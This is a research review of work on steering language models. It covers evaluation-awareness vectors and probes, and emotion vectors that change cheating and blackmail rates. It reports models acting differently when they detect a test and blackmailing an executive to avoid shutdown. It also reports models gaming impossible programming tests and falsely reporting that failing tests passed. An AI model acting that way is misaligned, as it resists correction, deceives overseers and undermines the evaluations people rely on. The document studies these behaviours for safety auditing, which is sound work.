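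Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that only weakened the model's scruples would remove them. This makes the result better evidence than misconduct would be that steering can change whether a model acts as if it is being tested. But training had created the link between evaluations and type hints, and a model's natural reasons for behaving well in a test may be harder to suppress.

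Donnelly and colleagues built a second model of this kind from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped it from discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. They then tried to change how often it wrote the symbol, by adding a sentence to the system prompt or by steering with a vector built from Hua and colleagues' prompt pairs. The table gives the percentage of replies with the symbol. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and WildChat contains real users' conversations.

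| Condition | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99.7 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Prompt: this is an evaluation | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Vector towards evaluation | 99.9 | 100.0 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Prompt: this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt: this is deployment | 98.3 | 97.9 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Vector towards deployment | 90.6 | 79.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

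Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that prompts steered better than vectors holds for the prompts that mention evaluation, but the vector reduced the model's use of the symbol more than the deployment prompt did on all 14 test sets. The model had learned a rule about evaluations, so a prompt that denies an evaluation tells it directly that the rule doesn't apply. A model might therefore drop the symbol because it is following the prompt, without otherwise treating the conversation as real. A model in a safety audit might also not believe such a prompt.

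The symbol is an imperfect measure of awareness. In an audit, the awareness that matters most is the suspicion that a request is a safety test. The original Qwen model sometimes wrote that it suspected this of harmful requests, but the symbol rarely appeared on such requests and appeared mostly on questions in exam format.

The team also tried to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. Their best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four test sets, and the best of the other methods reached 0.72. The direction that had worked best for steering scored 0.49, no better than chance. A direction built from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also scored close to chance. Steering with a vector can therefore change a behaviour that depends on evaluation awareness even when the activation along that vector doesn't indicate whether the model is aware.

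### Stated and unstated awareness

A model can mention tests less often without having become worse at recognizing them. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute results for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of an evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The question may have prompted some of the recognition, but both models were asked.

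In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues compared stated and internal awareness of being tested in six open models, including Olmo and Qwen models. For each model, they built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer, each probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. The models then answered 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, and a judge model rated how clearly each reply showed evaluation awareness on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0.

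Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's reading and the judge's score stayed below 0.19. The judge scored so many replies 0 that any correlation would be low, so this is not strong evidence that the two are separate. In Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of replies scored above 0, a probe that ranked all of those above the rest would reach only 0.41. In Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% did, it would reach 0.07. Random directions are a fairer comparison, and their highest correlation was larger than the probe's in four of the six models. The probe therefore gave little or no useful information about which replies would mention a test.

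Steering towards the evaluation side still made models mention tests more. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the scores, because they were already close to zero. Auditors of any model that rarely mentions tests therefore can't use a fall in stated awareness to show that the vector worked.

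Anthropic has since tried to read from a model's activations whether it believes it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used these descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

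The team described 50 activations from each transcript and flagged the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any description mentioned an evaluation. If one description in 100 mentioned an evaluation by mistake, this rule would flag about 40% of transcripts. But it flagged only two of 50 internal coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations, so such mistakes must be rare on ordinary coding work.

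False alarms are harder to rule out on the tests themselves. The describing network is a copy of Claude, so it could recognize a famous test from traces of the engineer and the affair even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often include false details, and they advise trusting recurring themes more than specific claims. The readings fell when they made scenarios more realistic, but the added realism would also make the describing network less likely to recognize a test. The readings also moved in the expected direction when the team steered evaluation awareness. This is more useful evidence because steering leaves the scenario unchanged, although the steering vector may also alter the description directly.

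### Whether the vector acts on refusal directly

The main objection to these audits is that the vector may make a model less likely to refuse, regardless of whether it believes it is being tested. An audit would then overstate how much the model's good behaviour depends on recognizing tests. The objection is plausible because Li and colleagues found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction can predict its effect on safety.

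Feng and colleagues studied this in QwQ-32B in November 2026 by changing individual neurons in the feed-forward steps. They measured how each neuron's activity differed between sentences where the model wrote that it was being tested and other sentences in the same reasoning traces. They then held the neurons with the largest differences at their average activity in the other sentences. Before this change, QwQ and three versions of Olmo mentioned testing in 12.6% to 51.8% of replies. Holding 5,000 neurons this way reduced the rate to at most 1.4%, while holding random neurons had little effect.

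In QwQ, fixing many of these neurons also made refusals less common. To find out why, the team repeated the experiment but kept each layer's output along the refusal direction unchanged. Mentions of testing stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned. On a set of 440 harmful requests, the team divided the drop in refusals into three parts, with ranges that depend on how many neurons they fixed:

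| Explanation | Share of the drop in refusals |
|---|---|
| The neurons' direct output along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Missing statements about being tested | 4–10% |
| Other internal changes, including any loss of unstated awareness | 39–47% |

The share for missing statements is so small that it could be zero. On a test of harmful tasks, fixing only 1,000 neurons sharply reduced mentions of testing but left refusals near their natural rate.

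The direct output is harder to interpret. If the neurons push towards refusal only when the model recognizes a test, this output is how the belief affects refusal. It supports the objection only if the neurons also push towards refusal for other reasons. In replies that never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when the team fixed 30,000 neurons, but only to 54.5% when it fixed random ones. This suggests that the neurons also push towards refusal for other reasons, but the model may have recognized some of these tests without saying so.

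Anthropic considered a similar objection to its own audit and thought it unlikely to hold, because its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. Feng and colleagues' result weakens this defence. Only three of the 147 sentences they used to find the neurons in QwQ contained explicit refusal wording, yet the neurons affected refusal directly.

### Conflicting effects on safety

Suppressing evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 150 harmful tasks. Each task had a realistic version, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University, and an obviously invented one, such as forging one from "Test University". They steered the models by adding a probe's direction to selected weights or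 subtracting it, which is a small edit to the model rather than activation steering. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks each model carried out before and after they suppressed its awareness.

| Model | Realistic, before | Realistic, after | Invented, before | Invented, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 68.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 28.8 | 69.7 | 53.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 15.4 |

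Qwen3 became much less safe, and the other two somewhat safer. Distill-Qwen's change on realistic tasks was only about four tasks. Increasing awareness made all three models carry out more harmful tasks, though the increase in Qwen3 was slight. The main results include no random edits for comparison, so some of Qwen3's change could come from general damage to the model.

QwQ is also the model that refused less often in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Its response may be the opposite here because "this is a test" can combine two beliefs. Thinking that someone is checking whether it will refuse gives a model a reason to refuse, but if it thinks the university doesn't exist, it may see no harm in forging a transcript. Before steering, all three models carried out more of the invented tasks than the realistic ones. Abdelnabi and Salem's edit also weakened both beliefs. In QwQ, it reduced the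 share of replies that mentioned an evaluation from 17.7% to 0.8% and the share that mentioned an invented scenario from 32.0% to 7.3%. The net effect on safety would then depend on which belief mattered more for a given model and task.

Suppressing models' awareness of being tested also failed to increase self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace an AI system with a better-scoring one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. They counted a pair as self-preserving if the model favoured its assigned system both times. If models hide this bias during tests, suppressing awareness should reveal more of it.

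In Nemotron 49B, suppression barely changed the rate, from 56.7% to 56.2%, while steering towards awareness lowered it to 39.9%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the rate, but the rate already varied so much between runs that the changes mean little. Before steering, both models mentioned being tested in only about 1% of replies. If they rarely recognized the test, suppression had little to remove, so the Nemotron result doesn't show that suppression would also leave the rate unchanged in a more aware model.

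### What would show that the belief is gone

Steering may reduce a model's statements about testing without removing its belief that it is being tested, so researchers also have to check the internal representation of that belief and its effect on behaviour. Feng and colleagues found that fixing the neurons they had selected lowered a probe's reading of evaluation awareness before the model had written anything. Fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the reading by 1.98 units, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop may have come from disturbing the model in general. Probe results would be more convincing if researchers first showed that the probes could predict the symbol in a model like the one Donnelly and colleagues trained.

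The effect on behaviour is easier to test if researchers also steer the model in real conversations. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in a test and 80% of similar requests from real users, and the difference comes entirely from recognizing the test. Steering that only removes the belief of being tested should lower the refusal rate in the test to 80% and leave the rate with real users unchanged, while steering that weakens refusal directly should lower both rates.

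Auditors could also subtract the refusal direction from their vectors, as Feng and colleagues did for neurons, and rerun the Claude scenarios. If the model still deleted the files, a direct effect along that direction would not explain the deletion, though the vector could still weaken other ethical behaviour. Testing a harmless habit, such as writing type hints, would help rule that out. If steering brought the habit to its deployment level and left refusals to real users unchanged, and a validated probe found no trace of the belief, the most likely explanation would be that steering had removed the belief.

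## Emotion steering that changes conduct but not tone

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported adding and subtracting a vector for desperation while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on programming tasks. When they added it, the model cheated more often. In one transcript, it cheated while writing calm, orderly prose that showed no sign of desperation.

### Building the vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. It was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one story for "desperate", a character searches a recycling bin at 11 p.m. for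 a letter she is waiting for.

The team averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get the vector for an emotion word, they took the average over that word's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on unemotional dialogues, because these added noise.

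Several checks suggest that the vectors represent more than particular words. On a large set of other documents, each vector responded most strongly to text that showed its emotion. In another check, a user writes that he feels great after taking Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams changed only one digit, but it increased the reading for "terrified" in the later layers. When steered with the "desperate" vector, the model completed "He feels" with "desperate and hopeless".

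Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that these representations make it behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They don't claim that it feels anything. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and they track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in living things also reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, which the representations in Claude don't appear to do.

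### Cheating on impossible tasks

The team gave Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code. A steering strength of 0.1 means the added vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation. The table gives the approximate cheating rate over all seven tasks, and the rate on one of them, adding up a list of numbers.

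| Vector | All tasks, −0.1 | All tasks, +0.1 | List task, −0.05 | List task, unsteered | List task, +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

In the list task, the model's function had to add up 100,000 numbers in a tenth of a millisecond, about a fifth of the time Python's built-in function needs. However, the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, and the sum of such a list is half its length times the sum of its first and last numbers. One cheating solution checked the first ten numbers for even spacing and then used this formula. It passed the tests, but it would give a wrong total for a list that became irregular at the eleventh number.

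Sofroniew and colleagues don't report a control with random vectors on these tasks. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, because adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects. The results for "calm" are not fully independent evidence. The "calm" vector makes the word "desperate" less likely, so the "calm" and "desperate" vectors probably point in partly opposite directions.

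The content of the "desperate" vector is less clear, because some of the desperate characters in the stories break rules. One man keeps contacting a woman after being warned that the police will arrest him. Another, about to lose his laboratory, emails copies of its research to his private address. The vector may therefore represent what desperate people do as well as how they feel. This would fit the team's explanation that the model learned from human writing how people behave under each emotion, but it would make "desperate" an imprecise label.

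### Composed cheating and visible panic

With the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, the model worked through the list task much as it did without steering. After the first failure, it said it would look at the test more carefully and wrote, "maybe I can cache results or use a formula". Sofroniew and colleagues found "no clearly visible signs of desperation or emotion in the transcript". With "calm" subtracted at the same strength, the model used the same trick but wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT. What if... what if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" and celebrated in capitals when the tests passed.

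The transcript was composed, but the model described its method openly, so the cheating was visible. Steered models sometimes invent premises to defend an imposed answer, but this one gave a fairly accurate account of what it was doing and left out only the steering that had made cheating more likely. A monitor could have caught it by looking for cheating but not by looking for signs of distress, because the transcript contained none.

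One transcript shows that emotion steering can change a model's conduct without the emotion appearing in the text, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't report ratings of tone across all the steered replies, and they observed that visible signs of emotion generally became more common as steering got stronger.

The same vector clearly changed the model's tone in a blackmail test similar to the one in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit. In the test, a company executive was due to wipe the model within minutes. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone. In one version of the scenario, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering, 72% with "desperate" added at a strength of 0.05, and 66% with "calm" subtracted. Steering the opposite way reduced the rate to zero. With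 "desperate" added, the model's reasoning became frantic, and in one reply it concluded that a threat was "my only chance to survive". Perhaps the desperation showed here because the scenario gave the model a threat to write about, while the task with the slow sum did not.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate and made the model sound confident, with few moral reservations.

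### Emotions that a situation implies but nobody expresses

The team also looked for a representation of emotions that a speaker keeps hidden. They generated dialogues in which an introduction says that a speaker feels one emotion but displays another. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but discusses the news calmly with a colleague. The team generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 emotions and averaged the speaker's activations for each hidden emotion.

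The resulting vectors activated on phrases such as "I am not angry" from people who had reason to be angry. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent turning an emotion aside rather than having it. They overlap little with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

In one steering example, the prompt describes David, who has just lost his grandmother, and a friend who offers to help. Without steering, the model has David say that he feels lost. With the sadness deflection vector added, he says "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." With the ordinary "sad" vector subtracted, he says "I'm so glad you're here. I'm really excited about this." Both interventions remove open grief from the text, but only adding the deflection vector makes David sound as if he is hiding it.

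While the model drafted a politely worded blackmail email, the anger deflection vector was active and the ordinary "angry" vector much less so. Steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail rates, which suggests that they don't represent a hidden motive such as anger. The desperation deflection vector was also active during ordinary puzzles, such as finding a word whose letters add up to a given number, so its activity is poor evidence that a model is concealing something.

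A further search for lasting hidden emotions failed. The team trained a probe on dialogues with expressed, hidden and irrelevant emotions. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form that such a probe can't detect.

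### The warning about concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may leave the representations in place and teach it to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. This is a conjecture, since they didn't train any model that way. The steered model's calm tone while cheating gives the conjecture little direct support, because the experimenters added the desperation themselves and a model that doesn't mention an influence on its code isn't necessarily hiding it.

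The closest evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which a training penalty led a model to hide its intention to cheat. But the model was rewarded for cheating, and emotions may not be tied to reward in the same way.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that made it an assistant. Readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" rose, those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" fell, and the model's replies to flattery became blunter. Training can therefore change a model's internal readings along with its tone. But the comparison doesn't test the conjecture, because it doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing emotional language.

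### Tests on open models

Anthropic studied a single closed model and released no code. The post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* points this out and rebuilds the vectors on Llama 3.1 8B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines relationships between the vectors in a Gemma model, without steering it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved emotion readings in the expected direction in all nine models tested, but this is weak evidence because steering shifts such readings automatically.

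*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) is the best test of cheating. It used vectors built for three open models from each model's own stories. The tasks included programming problems with contradictory tests, business assignments in which the model could copy a competitor's work, and programming problems with a forbidden function that returned the answer.

| Model and task | Desperation | Cheating, unsteered | Cheating, steered |
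|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, contradictory tests | Subtracted | 97% | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, another such problem | Added | 41% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B, contradictory tests | Subtracted | 42% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B, business assignments | Subtracted | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, forbidden function | Subtracted | 19% | 11% |

The Qwen results support Anthropic's finding, and a random vector had no effect on the first problem. Gemma's drop from 42% to 28% could be chance, because each setting had only 44 to 60 runs. Gemma's instructions for the business assignments also didn't clearly forbid copying, so it may not have treated copying as cheating. In GPT-OSS, one random direction reduced cheating to under 1% by making the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. A drop in that model is therefore poor evidence that desperation caused the cheating.

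Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues focused mainly on a different vector, which they call "task badness". They built it by contrasting stories about work going badly with stories about work going well, and banned emotional language from both. Subtracting this vector lowered Qwen's cheating from 97% to 39%, a larger drop than the desperation vector produced. The stories contained no cheating, which makes it less likely that such vectors work only by representing people who break rules. The team then split the vector into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion vectors and a remainder. When the two parts were scaled to equal length, the emotional part reduced cheating to 33% and the remainder to 70%, so a blend of negative emotions had more effect than desperation alone.

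Unlike the earlier steering, adding the task badness vector made emotion visible in Qwen's writing. It wrote more about frustration and failure, including "I've been going in circles". Composure also varied with the task in Anthropic's experiments, so steering that changes conduct but not tone may be fairly unusual.

Less cheating is not always an improvement. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted task badness at double strength, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. At the lower strength, it still recognized that the tests contradicted each other and kept trying honest fixes for longer.

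Emotion steering has worked less well in very small models. *does gpt 2 have a fear direction* describes GPT-2 repeating "I was so confused" under strong fear steering. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a blog post about Gemma 2 2B, adding calm and confidence together raised cheating from 26% to 44% on one task and lowered it from 46% to 8% on another. Subtracting calm alone barely changed cheating on the first task and lowered it to 24% on the second, whereas it had increased cheating in Claude. These figures are rough because the two models used as judges often classified the same reply differently.

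Unsteered models show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret because the researchers did not change the activations themselves, as they did in the steering experiments. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, the "desperate" reading rose as Sonnet 4.5 failed the tests and fell after it cheated successfully. In Qwen, the task badness reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length over the ten turns before the model cheated, but hardly changed in runs without cheating. That rise is only about a tenth of the steering that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues applied, and they conclude that it probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs naturally. In 73% of the runs in which Qwen never cheated, the reading at some point reached the level at which Qwen cheated in other runs.
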